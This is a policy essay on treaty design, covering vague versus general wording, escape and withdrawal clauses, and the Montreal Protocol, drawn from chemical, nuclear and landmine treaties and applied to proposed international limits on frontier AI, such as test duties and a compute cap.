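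States may generally do whatever no rule of international law forbids, a principle that lawyers trace to the *Lotus* case of 1927, so a gap in a treaty usually works as permission. Canfil points out that the wording therefore determines who has to act when a new technology appears. Under a specific rule, the inventor can carry on while other states try to persuade it to accept an amendment, whereas under a general rule the inventor has to explain why its device is an exception. A government that expects to keep its technological lead therefore has a reason to prefer long, exact lists of what is prohibited.

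### How researchers measure imprecision

The most careful measurements of vagueness come from people reading treaties one at a time. *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, by Koremenos and Hong, uses a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection. Trained coders rated each agreement from very vague to very precise, according to how easy it would be to tell whether a state was complying.

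| Subject | Very vague | Somewhat vague | Somewhat precise | Very precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0% | 2% | 62% | 36% |
| Environment | 2% | 28% | 49% | 21% |
| Human rights | 7% | 32% | 46% | 15% |
| Security | 2% | 17% | 45% | 36% |

Two people coded each agreement separately. A third then checked the precision scores across the whole sample and changed 15% of them, all but one by a single step. That is respectable agreement for this kind of judgement, though those scores remain open to argument.

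Koremenos (2016) argues in *(Im)precision and reservations* that vagueness can be a sensible choice for states that do want to cooperate, so vague human rights promises are not necessarily insincere. Her paper with Hong gives the example of child labour. If one country protects children up to 18 and another only up to 15, both still prefer the agreement to having none, so they can leave "child" undefined. Missile treaties, by contrast, need exact numbers, because if two rivals promise to "reduce ballistic weapons" and one cuts far more than the other, the one that cut more would rather have had no treaty.

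The sample fits this explanation. Agreements were significantly more precise when states had to settle on the same exact outcome than when they disagreed about terms but could accept different versions. Once Koremenos and Hong controlled for such differences and for the number of parties, human rights agreements were no longer significantly vaguer than security agreements. One weakness is that the coders had to infer the states' bargaining problem partly from the agreement itself, although different people coded the problem and the wording. If this explanation also applies to AI, states could probably tolerate vague wording in a duty to report accidents but not in a mutual limit on building powerful models.

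The scale still mixes generality with vagueness. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 prohibits "any measures of a military nature" and gives bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests as examples. Koremenos and Hong call this only somewhat precise because the list of examples is incomplete. But because the list is incomplete, the ban can apply to weapons that nobody had thought of in 1959. Koremenos and Hong's example of very precise wording is export quotas for coffee, which can't apply to anything else.

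Counting words takes less work. Political scientists have built a dictionary of 54 words that tend to make a duty vague. It starts with seven that scholars often complain about ("appropriate", "reasonable", "critical", "necessary", "essential", "substantial" and "adequate") and adds 47 synonyms. They measure a treaty's imprecision as the share of its sentences that contain at least one of the 54 words. Across the founding treaties of 76 international organisations, the average was 9.3%. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which Cold War rivals spent more than two years negotiating, had the highest score, at 23.4%.

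The 1967 declaration that founded ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, had the lowest score. It contains none of the 54 words, so it counts as perfectly precise on this measure. But it is a short text about aims such as economic growth and regional peace, and its five founders wanted to keep their cooperation informal. Words like "appropriate" weaken duties, and the declaration has hardly any duties to weaken. A score of zero can therefore mean either that a treaty is exact or that it imposes almost no duties.

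The dictionary also does not measure generality. "No vehicles" and "no horse-drawn carriages" both score zero, although only the first would have kept out the motor car. The dictionary is more useful for comparing how heavily negotiators hedge. Among the 76 treaties, hedging words were more common where a single major power was among the founders, and where members gave more authority to permanent staff. The number of founding states made no clear difference. This is some evidence against the idea that negotiators use vague wording mainly to get many states to sign, though 76 treaties are too few to rule out a modest effect.

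### A contest for lawyers

Canfil tested the effect of wording on practising lawyers and advanced law students. He recruited them through national security law societies at five American law schools for a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes. More than 1,000 people registered, and 450 took part. The participants came from 62 countries, but two thirds were American.

Each contestant received a file set in 2039. In it, every country has ratified an Orbital Convention, which allows each country 1,000 "restricted" satellites and any number of "permitted" ones. One country has invented a new satellite called XNS and already has 1,000 restricted satellites. The contestant had to advise whether XNS counts as restricted, in which case launching it would break the treaty.

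Canfil then varied three things at random, which produced eight versions of the file.

- **The technology.** The familiar XNS flew a slightly unusual orbit of an ordinary kind. The novel one followed a path that never repeats, shaped by the combined gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun.
- **The wording.** The specific treaty defined restricted satellites partly by their "planetary barycenter", a centre of gravity tied to a planet. The looser treaty referred to a "gravitational centerpoint", which need not involve a planet.
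- **The client.** Some contestants advised a neutral registration office that wanted an unbiased answer. The rest advised the government that had invented XNS and regarded it as a top national priority.

Contestants said whether the treaty restricted the XNS satellite and how confident they were. Canfil combined the two answers into a score on a seven-point scale, where a positive score means "restricted". Each contestant also wrote a legal brief. Canfil had asked for thirty minutes of work, but the typical contestant spent more than two hours.

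Contestants readily applied the specific wording to the familiar satellite, for which Canfil reports an estimate of 1.659. They were reluctant to apply it to the novel satellite, for which the estimate is −4.837. These figures can't be average scores, because a seven-point scale centred on zero runs only from −3 to +3. They look like terms in a statistical model. If so, specific wording scored about 1.7 points higher than the looser wording for the familiar satellite. Novelty then lowered its relative score by 4.8 points, leaving it about 3.2 points below the looser wording for the novel satellite.

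Under the looser wording, contestants tended to judge XNS restricted regardless of its orbit. The client made very little difference to the score. Working for the self-interested government changed it by −0.272, which was not statistically significant. However, among contestants who found XNS restricted, those working for the neutral office mostly argued from the plain meaning of the text, while those working for the government wrote more about the government's credibility and warned that other countries would not accept a convenient reading.

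The study's design partly explains the result for the specific text. Canfil wrote a definition that mentioned planets and then invented a satellite that did not orbit one in the usual way, so lawyers were likely to notice the gap. The finding about the client is more interesting, because one might expect a lawyer with an ambitious client and a loosely worded text to find a reading that allows what the client wants.

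But contestants were trying to win a prize for a clear, consistent and persuasive brief, and they knew a senior law professor would be among the judges. They risked nothing by telling an imaginary government that it could not have its satellite, and that advice may even have helped them impress the professor. A real legal adviser might lose their job for giving it, and a real government can ignore it. The contestants also had mainly American legal training, though one in five had studied law abroad as well. Lawyers trained in Moscow or Beijing might read a treaty differently.

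The experiment also cannot separate the effects of vagueness from those of generality. The looser treaty differed from the specific one in four provisions, two general and two vague, and every contestant who read it saw all four. Canfil regards this as a tougher test, because the vague provisions should have encouraged evasion and the lawyers still mostly agreed. That is reasonable evidence that generality can outweigh some vagueness, but it doesn't show how much harm vagueness does, because nobody read a treaty that was only vague. The experiment also used a single invented treaty about satellites, so it is hard to know how well the result applies to other treaties.

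Every country was also already a member of the Orbital Convention under either wording, so none had to decide whether to join. In the real world, the government that hopes to build XNS might read "gravitational centerpoint" during the negotiations and refuse to sign.

### Tear gas and the Geneva Protocol

Canfil supports the experiment with two cases from the history of chemical weapons, and both need correcting.

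The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and similar materials. The text is shorter than 350 words and doesn't mention tear gas. By 1965, American and South Vietnamese forces were using powerful new kinds of tear gas in combat. The United States had helped to write the Protocol but had never ratified it, and in 1969 President Nixon's officials decided that joining would help them in later arms talks. But many other countries thought the ban covered tear gas. In Canfil's account, American lawyers could not find a credible way around the general wording, so the government accepted the broad reading, gave up tear gas in war and joined in 1975.

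The records show that the wording put pressure on Washington. In 1971 the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Report on the Geneva Protocol of 1925* listed the disadvantages of keeping the right to be the first to use tear gas. The United States would be at odds with most of the Protocol's members. An enemy could call American use of tear gas a breach and use it to justify something much worse. If the United Nations asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion, the court would probably disagree with the American position.

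Tear gas could also be lethal in enclosed spaces, which made it harder to argue that it was different in kind from poison gas. *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* (2017) cites a calculation that one standard American tear gas grenade, thrown into a ten-cubic-metre shelter, could produce a lethal dose within two minutes.

But governments had not agreed on one reading. In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted by 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, that the Protocol's ban extended to all chemical agents. According to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, 51 of the Protocol's 98 parties voted against the American view and two, Australia and Portugal, voted with it. Thirty abstained, five were absent, and ten did not belong to the UN. The abstainers included Britain, which thought that the Protocol permitted one modern type of tear gas, and Japan,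 which later took a view similar to the American one. The text was also less clear than it looks, because the equally authentic French version has "similaire" where the English has "other", and other gases need not be similar ones.

The United States did not accept the broad reading when it joined, either. On 22 January 1975 President Ford signed the ratification and, in the White House's *Statement by the President* (1975), reaffirmed the American understanding that the Protocol did not cover riot control agents, meaning tear gas and similar irritants. He renounced their first use in war only as a matter of national policy, which a later president can change. In April, *Executive Order 11850* (Ford, 1975) made an exception for "defensive military modes to save lives". It introduced four examples, including the rescue of downed aircrew and the control of rioting prisoners, with the words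 "such as", which left room for others.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does name riot control agents and forbids their use as a method of warfare, but the US kept its exception. Arms Control Law's *'Tear-gas': authorised at home, banned in war?* (2020) describes how the Senate approved the treaty on the condition that Ford's order stay in place. In 2003 President George W. Bush authorised riot control agents in Iraq under specific circumstances. Pentagon officials called this legal, but many experts thought that using them in a military operation would violate the convention, according to the Arms Control Association's *Military Authorized to Use Riot Control Agents in Iraq*.

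So the general wording probably helped to change US practice, although the United States kept its stated interpretation of the law. After 1975, its forces could use tear gas in war only for limited purposes and with the president's approval. The Senate also contributed to this change because it could block the treaty. In 1971, officials expected the Protocol to fall short of a two-thirds majority if the administration insisted on its own reading, and in a 1974 memorandum Henry Kissinger told them to consult key senators on the new policy. Without the Senate's power, disapproval abroad might have achieved less.

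The case also hints at how general wording affects participation, which the experiment could not show. Nixon sent the Protocol to the Senate in 1970, but the Senate did not approve it until the end of 1974, largely because of the argument over tear gas and herbicides. The general wording delayed the entry of an important state, which kept its own interpretation when it finally joined.

### Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention

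In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent the Soviet Union had developed in secret. Both survived, although Canfil writes that they died. Their health was improving by 12 April, according to MacLeod's *OSCE statement on nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Wiltshire* (2018). Dawn Sturgess, a British woman, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that had held the poison. In December 2025 a British inquiry found Russia responsible for her death, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

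Canfil presents the Novichok case as a failure of specific wording. The Chemical Weapons Convention runs to about 200 pages and has annexes, called schedules, that list chemicals individually or by family. These schedules did not include the Novichoks. Canfil concludes that other members could not allege a violation and had to amend the treaty with the help of the country that had invented the poison.

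The convention's main ban does not depend on the list, however. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, publishes a definition that covers toxic chemicals generally, except where a state intends them for permitted purposes and holds them in types and quantities that fit those purposes. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill or incapacitate through its action on the processes of life. This general rule would apply even to a newly invented nerve agent. The schedules identify the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. The OPCW (2019) prints them with a note that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

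Britain relied on this straight away. On 14 March 2018, its ambassador Wilson described the attack as a use of chemical weapons in *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons 87th Executive Council session*, long before any Novichok was on the list. The Associated Press reported that Britain also accused Russia at the UN Security Council of a "serious breach" of the convention because it had never declared its Novichoks. Russia denied responsibility. The difficulties were proving who had carried out the attack and getting other states to act, and a perfect list of chemicals would not have solved either problem.

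Canfil's wider point about lists still holds. According to HSToday, adding the Novichoks brought them under the convention's strict verification rules. Leaving them out had therefore been a real weakness, and fixing it took more than two years. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed families of chemicals so broad that they included at least 300 billion possible molecules, many of them not very toxic. One of Russia's narrower proposals covered seven. The new entries took effect in June 2020. Two months later, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that was not on the list.

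The convention is therefore a better model than either Canfil's account or a simple choice between general and specific wording would suggest. Its list specified for inspectors and chemical companies exactly what to report, which a definition based on a state's intentions could not do by itself. When the list fell behind, inspectors lost information, but the general definition still prohibited Russia from poisoning people with unlisted chemicals.

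### An AI clause in three versions

The same choice arises in almost any AI agreement. Suppose governments have agreed on this duty and only have to fill in the blank: "Each party shall ensure that developers test ___ for the ability to help make biological weapons, before release."

"Language models trained to predict text" is specific wording, "models that raise significant concerns" is vague, and "AI systems, however developers build them" is general.

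Three years after the agreement takes effect, a company builds a system that is very good at designing viruses. It learns biology by running millions of simulated experiments, a method the negotiators had never heard of, and it never learns to predict text.

| Version | An ordinary language model | The new system | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Needs a test | Needs no test until states amend the clause | Goes out of date |
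| Vague | Open to argument | Open to argument | Each government decides for itself |
| General | Needs a test | Needs a test | Takes in many harmless systems |

Under the specific version, the company's government can truthfully say that the duty does not apply. The other governments can ask for an amendment, but they will be asking a country that has just gained an advantage. Adding Novichok agents to the list of controlled chemicals took over two years, and in that time the company could release several more systems.

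The vague version was never much of a constraint. It seems more adaptable because it allows a government to find the new system concerning, but it doesn't require any government to do so. The company's government will say that its own scientists have no significant concerns, while a neighbour says that it has plenty. They could have had the same argument about an ordinary language model on the day they signed, so the clause has not become any worse over time.

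Under the general version, the company's government would have to make the embarrassing argument that its product is not an AI system. Canfil's contestants mostly declined to make arguments of this kind. But the general clause also covers chess programs and spam filters, and no sensible government wants to pay for tests of whether these can design smallpox. A ban on all vehicles in a park has a similar problem, because it also keeps out ambulances in an emergency.

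It would be better to limit the duty to systems with a use that outsiders can see, such as "AI systems that answer scientific questions or design molecules, however developers build them", than to "AI systems that can help make biological weapons". Nobody knows which systems can help make such weapons until somebody has tested them, so a developer could skip the test and say that the duty never applied. The first wording is general about the method, which is likely to change, and more specific about the use, which probably changes more slowly. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly leaves the chemical open and fixes the kind of harm.

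Governments could also copy the convention's two layers, with a general duty to test every system of the relevant kind and a separate list of the types for which developers must file detailed reports. If a new type of system were not yet on the list, other governments would learn less about it, but its developer would still have to test it.

The words "test" and "release" in the sentence are also still vague. If the blank is filled with a general term but "test" stays undefined, every government will agree that the new system needs a test, but the least careful government will run a very short one.

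It is also unclear whether general wording would encourage or discourage states from joining. The studies of numerical targets suggest that some kinds of precision deter states, but they did not compare general bans with specific ones. A country with few AI companies might prefer a general clause, since under a specific one it would have to seek an amendment for every new method. The United States and China have more to lose from a rule that covers inventions they have not made yet. They might insist on specific wording, or sign the general version while declaring that it does not apply to the activities they care about, as the United States did over tear gas.

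## Escape clauses, withdrawal and built-in revision

A government may be happy with the wording of a duty and still worry that one day it will be unable to fulfil it. A war, a recession or a rival's breakthrough can make a duty much harder to meet. Negotiators can plan for this by letting a state suspend the duty temporarily or leave the agreement, or by giving the parties a way to change the duty for everyone.

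### What an escape should cost

Most trade agreements contain an escape clause. A country that has promised low tariffs can raise them temporarily if a surge of imports threatens one of its industries. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) argues that such a clause works only if using it carries a penalty. Without one, governments will use the clause whenever it suits them. But if the penalty is too heavy, a government in serious trouble will abandon the agreement instead.

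Suppose staying in an agreement is worth 10 to a state, because of the future cooperation it would lose by leaving. Breaking the rules for a year usually gains it 2, but gains it 12 in the rare year when a large industry is close to collapse. Each year the state can comply, use the escape clause and accept its penalty, or break the rules outside the clause and lose the 10.

| Price of escape | Ordinary year (gain of 2) | Rare bad year (gain of 12) |
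|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escapes, 1 ahead | Escapes, 11 ahead |
| 5 | Complies | Escapes, 7 ahead |
| 15 | Complies | Leaves, 2 ahead |

If the penalty for using the escape clause is 1, the state uses it every year. Its partners will do the same, so the cooperation will soon be worth much less than 10. If the penalty is 5, the state uses the clause only in a bad year and then returns to compliance. If the penalty is 15, using the clause in a bad year would make the state 3 worse off than complying, while withdrawing would make it 2 better off, so it withdraws, just as it would if the agreement had no escape clause.

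The price therefore has to be more than 2 and less than 10. The upper limit falls if a government cares less about the future, for example because it expects to lose the next election.

A usable escape clause can make an agreement last much longer. Suppose two states have this agreement and each independently has a 10% chance of a bad year. If the price of escape is too high for either state to use it, the agreement has about a 12% chance of surviving ten years. At a price of 5 it survives, although each state is outside the rules about one year in ten.

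In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a state that uses an escape clause accepts the penalty without being forced to, because the other members would otherwise treat its escape as cheating and stop cooperating. An international body only has to tell those members whether the state has done so, so the penalty must be something they can see.

Trade history partly supports the model. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world trade agreement from 1947, a country that used the escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or let them retaliate. Governments used the clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They imposed anti-dumping duties, which target goods that foreigners sell at unfairly low prices and required no compensation, more than 2,000 times from 1970. In the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization, governments made the escape clause easier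 to use by banning retaliation for the first three years of an escape, hoping that members would use it instead of the alternatives.

Some currency agreements have made escape too easy and others too hard. After the Second World War, countries with fixed exchange rates could devalue if they suffered a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term even economists could not define, and Rosendorff and Milner report that countries often devalued. Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism became steadily stricter about devaluation, and Britain and Italy left it in 1992. The model predicts that members will leave when escape is too hard, though currency speculators gave the two governments very little choice.

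The evidence on compensation fits the model less well. Helfer describes research showing that compensation and retaliation had almost disappeared from GATT practice while governments kept using the clause. Members came to rely on a different deterrent. A country had to show that its circumstances met the clause's conditions, and others could challenge it before a tribunal, as they did when the United States put tariffs on steel in 2002. The burden of defending an escape before a tribunal can therefore deter its use, but a self-judging clause removes that burden entirely.

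An escape clause also matters little to a government that can break the rules without consequences. Helfer cites a study of states of emergency from 1976 to 2007, which found that stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to formally suspend their human rights duties. Governments that did not fear judges or voters had little need to suspend them formally.

### How common the exits are

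*Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) uses the same random sample of 234 agreements as her study of vagueness. It reports escape clauses in 19% of them and withdrawal clauses in 70%. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, had no escape clause, withdrawal clause or expiry date. Her opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, adds that the typical agreement expires after a fixed term. More than 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones do so.

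If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave only if every party consents, if the parties evidently meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

Rosendorff and Milner expect escape clauses where leaders can't predict what voters and industries will demand. This fits trade, and also their observation that most of the main nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow had no escape clause. They suggest that sudden domestic pressure is less common in arms control, partly because the armed forces help to shape the agreements. A simpler reason may be that a tariff does most of its damage while it lasts, but a country that builds missiles for a year still has them afterward. Their model leaves this out because it assumes that a state which returns to the rules keeps no advantage over the others.

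Withdrawal clauses vary in more predictable ways. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, reports Koremenos's finding that notice periods tend to be longer where states are tempted to cheat, presumably because the others need time to react. Some treaties also bar withdrawal for an initial period, which tends to be longer where governments want to bind their successors. The Paris Agreement bars withdrawal for three years and then requires one year's notice, so President Trump's first withdrawal took effect only in November 2020, the day after the election he lost.

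States withdraw from few multilateral treaties. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, from only 191 of the 5,416 treaties in his data. In some cases, the state was only replacing an old treaty with a newer one on the same subject. Exit clauses therefore don't usually lead to mass withdrawal, although many of the treaties that no state left probably required too little of their members to be worth leaving.

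Richard Bilder is only partly right that an easy exit reduces the need for other protections. Koremenos argues that escape clauses, withdrawal rights and revision provisions each solve a different problem. A government that needs six months' relief gets little help from a right to leave, and a right to suspend obligations is of little use once a government has changed its mind for good. Three weapons treaties that lost members illustrate the difference.

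### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must describe those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but it decides for itself whether they are serious enough to justify leaving.

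North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It objected to joint military exercises by the United States and South Korea, and to a demand by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites. In June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, it suspended its notice. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving immediately, arguing that only one day of its old notice remained. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which surveys how earlier treaties ended as a guide to ending limits on AI, reports that this time North Korea blamed hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. Many parties have never accepted the withdrawal as valid, and Finke found no other party that had used the treaty's withdrawal clause. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon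 in October 2006.

An escape clause would almost certainly not have kept North Korea in the treaty. North Korea wanted a permanent arsenal, so permission to break the rules for a year or two would have been useful only as cover for building one. The notice period did some good in 1993, because it gave the United States three months to open talks, and North Korea stayed in the treaty for almost ten more years. North Korea ignored the notice period when it announced its withdrawal in 2003.

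### The United States and the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 strictly limited US and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, so that neither country could hope to survive a nuclear war that it started. Its exit clause also referred to extraordinary events and supreme interests, but required six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, after years of argument over what the treaty allowed, and the United States left in June 2002. Bush said that the treaty hindered work on defences against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles, and that relations with Russia had changed since the Cold War.

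The Soviet Union had collapsed ten years earlier, and the missiles that worried Bush mostly did not exist yet, so neither was a sudden event that made the treaty impossible to keep. But the clause left that judgement to Washington, and Russia called the decision to withdraw a mistake without claiming it was illegal. Builders started work on interceptor silos in Alaska within days of the treaty's end.

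A temporary escape would not have satisfied a government that wanted a permanent defence system, but revision might have. The Clinton and Bush administrations both tried to persuade Russia to accept looser terms, but Russia refused, and each party could veto any change. A deal that allowed a small defence against a few missiles could have saved the rest of the treaty.

### Five European states and the mine ban

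The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is much stricter. Its members may not use, make, store or transfer these mines, and they may not enter reservations. During the negotiations the United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, and it stayed out when the other governments refused. China, Russia and India also stayed out, but more than 160 countries joined.

The treaty lets members leave on six months' notice and with a full explanation. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025 and left in December. Finland gave notice in July and left in January 2026, and Poland gave notice in August and left in February. All five governments said the military threat from Russia had grown. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine and has no duty under the treaty to stop.

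An escape clause might have prevented these departures, but one that applied only in wartime would have come too late, because an army has to buy mines, store them and train with them before an invasion. The five governments would have needed permission to stockpile mines in peacetime, perhaps in return for declaring the stocks, mapping every minefield and paying for clearance afterwards. None of them was at war when it left, so they might well have accepted these terms and kept their other duties.

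But the Russian threat could last for decades, and Rosendorff and Milner's escape clause is meant for temporary difficulties, after which the state returns to the rules. Dozens of other members have hostile neighbours and could have claimed the same permission. Campaigners wanted a total ban partly because they hoped to make landmines disgraceful, like poison gas, which is difficult when respectable governments stockpile them. An escape clause might have kept five members while weakening the ban for all the others.

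Ukraine is also a member. If a state is at war when its notice period ends, its withdrawal takes effect only when the war ends, so Ukraine can't leave when it most wants to. In July 2025 it instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty has no clause that allows this, and several members objected.

### Ozone: a loose treaty, then an exact one

By contrast, the treaties that protect the ozone layer give a single state very little freedom to suspend its duties when circumstances change, but they make it easy for all the parties to revise those duties together.

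The Vienna Convention of 1985 was very loose. Its parties promised to take "appropriate measures" against activities likely to damage the ozone layer and to cooperate on research, but the treaty didn't limit any chemicals. Lawyers call this kind of treaty a framework convention because governments expect to add detailed agreements, called protocols, later.

The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. It named five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Industrial countries had to halve their use of the CFCs within about a decade, and developing countries had ten years longer.

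Governments also included a quick way to tighten these limits. The parties can adjust the schedule for any chemical already on the list. They try to reach consensus first, but if that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the industrial ones. The adjustment binds every party about six months after formal notice, even those that voted against it, without ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an ordinary amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

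The parties to the Montreal Protocol have relied on consensus rather than votes, and they have moved fast. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996.

A government that joined was therefore agreeing to duties it had not yet seen. Every country in the world still joined eventually, but the limits on trade with non-members and the payments that won over India probably mattered more than anything in the drafting.

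### Exemptions that shrank and one that did not

A few users could not give up CFCs by the deadline. After 1996, an industrial country that still needed them had to ask the other parties to approve a specific amount for a specific year. The parties would approve the request only if the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical for society, and nobody had a workable substitute. Most of the approved CFCs went into asthma inhalers. Drug companies gradually developed other propellants, and the requests for inhalers ended in the mid-2010s.

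The exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that strawberry and tomato growers used to sterilise soil, were much less successful at first. Industrial countries had to stop using it by 2005 except for uses the parties accepted as critical, and growers could qualify by showing that they would otherwise suffer serious market disruption. The United States obtained an exemption of roughly 9,500 tonnes for 2005, more than a third of what it had consumed in 1991. That looked a lot like abuse, but the parties kept reviewing the requests. By 2016 the American exemption was below 300 tonnes, and the United States then stopped requesting one.

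Governments may also use methyl bromide to kill pests in traded goods such as timber and grain. The protocol exempts this use without requiring approval. World consumption for this purpose has stayed at very roughly 10,000 tonnes a year since the 1990s.

The American exemption that needed regular approval fell by more than 95%, while the one that governments could apply by themselves hardly changed. The comparison is a little unfair, because many importing countries require the treatment covered by the second exemption, and good substitutes for it are harder to find. But if negotiators have to allow exceptions, they should probably require signatories to apply for them and to reapply regularly.

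The Montreal Protocol has worked very well. Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. In 2023 a UN-backed scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by around 2040 over most of the world, and by around 2066 over Antarctica.

Some producers did cheat. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. The scientists had detected the emissions by sampling air thousands of kilometres away, but nobody can detect a secret AI training run that way. The chemical industry was also fairly small, and its largest companies expected to make money from substitutes, whereas AI developers have no substitute to sell.

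### A framework convention for AI

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, the legal scholars Villalobos and Maas propose a framework convention on AI. They do not think the Council of Europe's convention fills this role, because it makes exceptions for national security, defence and other matters, and contains little about the most advanced models.

One concern is that the United States and its allies might write one treaty about the safety of AI models, while China and many developing countries write another about sharing the benefits. A framework convention could include loose commitments on both subjects and leave the details to protocols. It would also let governments put off decisions they are not ready to make. A detailed treaty written in a hurry could lock in bad rules for decades, because multilateral treaties are hard to amend.

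Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that framework conventions carry risks. Some governments will do only the minimum that a vague duty requires, and protocols can take a very long time. The Montreal Protocol came less than three years after the Vienna Convention, but the Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the climate convention did, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after it. Villalobos and Maas also cite the lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, who points out that governments tend to choose a framework because they are already deadlocked, so they can expect trouble when they negotiate the details.

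They propose a hybrid convention, with exact duties and verification wherever governments already agree and vague duties elsewhere. It would list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. It could also reserve some AI benefits, or access to members' markets, for countries that follow the rules.

The market incentive is the most promising part, since something similar worked for ozone. The deadlines are weaker than they look, because they require signatories only to negotiate, not to reach an agreement. The nuclear powers promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to pursue negotiations on disarmament, and more than fifty years later they still have thousands of warheads.

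Villalobos and Maas are also optimistic about how much governments agree on. Their evidence includes UN resolutions calling for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", a phrase that no government would oppose and that rules out nothing in particular. They suggest prohibiting, among other things, highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so a ban on these would face opposition.

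The Montreal adjustment procedure may be more useful than a series of protocols for a technology that changes every few months. Governments could ratify a treaty once, with its tests and limits in an annex, and then update the annex by a vote that binds everyone. But it would be very hard to persuade the United States or China to accept a rule it had voted against, especially one that changed a limit on computing power.

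### When to relax a limit on AI

Most proposals for limiting AI assume that the limits will end once AI is safer, but few explain how anyone would know that it is. Finke examined the main arms control and environmental treaties and found that none set out conditions for ending the whole agreement because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave early.

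Finke imagines an agreement between the NATO countries and China that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. The parties would raise the cap in steps as conditions were met. He rates possible conditions by how well they track the danger, how easily the parties could verify them, and how much sovereignty they leave to each state.

| Condition for raising the cap | Tracks the real danger | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty |
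|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium |
| A state cites extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No serious AI incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium |
| Governments create a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety research and preparedness improve enough | High | Medium | Medium |

The rating for incidents seems generous. Finke himself notes that it can be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its manufacturer caused harm, and that someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident. A few incident-free years under a cap would also reveal very little about what would happen without one.

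Improved safety is the most important condition and the hardest to write down. A council of experts could decide whether it has been met, but governments might not accept the council's view of the risks. The parties could instead require a particular achievement, such as a powerful model that skilled testers cannot trick into giving harmful answers. Finke discusses one such test, in which nobody defeated the system on all ten tasks in 3,000 hours. When the developer opened the system to the public, several people did so within five days.

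He therefore recommends postponing the decision. The cap would apply from the start and last for five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This reverses the order of the ozone treaties, where research came first and limits later, and it makes sense for a technology that develops so quickly.

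If the agreement ends unless the parties agree on something, though, a government that no longer wants the cap can escape it by refusing every proposal. Companies would also know the expiry date and could spend the fifth year preparing to race. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, the limits stay in force when the parties fail to agree.

### Four months' notice

Finke would let a state withdraw because of extraordinary events on four months' notice. He has in mind a case where a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The members would need to be free of the cap before that country catches up. The fastest planned construction of a very large data centre takes 12 months, but one company has completed a frontier data centre in about four, so Finke chooses four. This is fairly short, since only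 28% of notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements are four months or less.

The calculation protects members from an outsider, but a member could also secretly decide to leave. It could build its data centre while still in the agreement, which a cap on training alone would not forbid, and then give notice. If its rivals need ten months to get ready, four months' notice gives it a six-month head start. Members would therefore want at least ten months' notice from each other but no more than four when an outsider is catching up, and a single notice period can't meet both needs.

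An agreement could let a state withdraw on four months' notice if an independent body confirmed that a non-signatory was building the necessary facilities, and on a year's notice otherwise. Koremenos's finding about long notice periods also supports this approach, since a cap on AI training is the kind of duty that tempts states to cheat.

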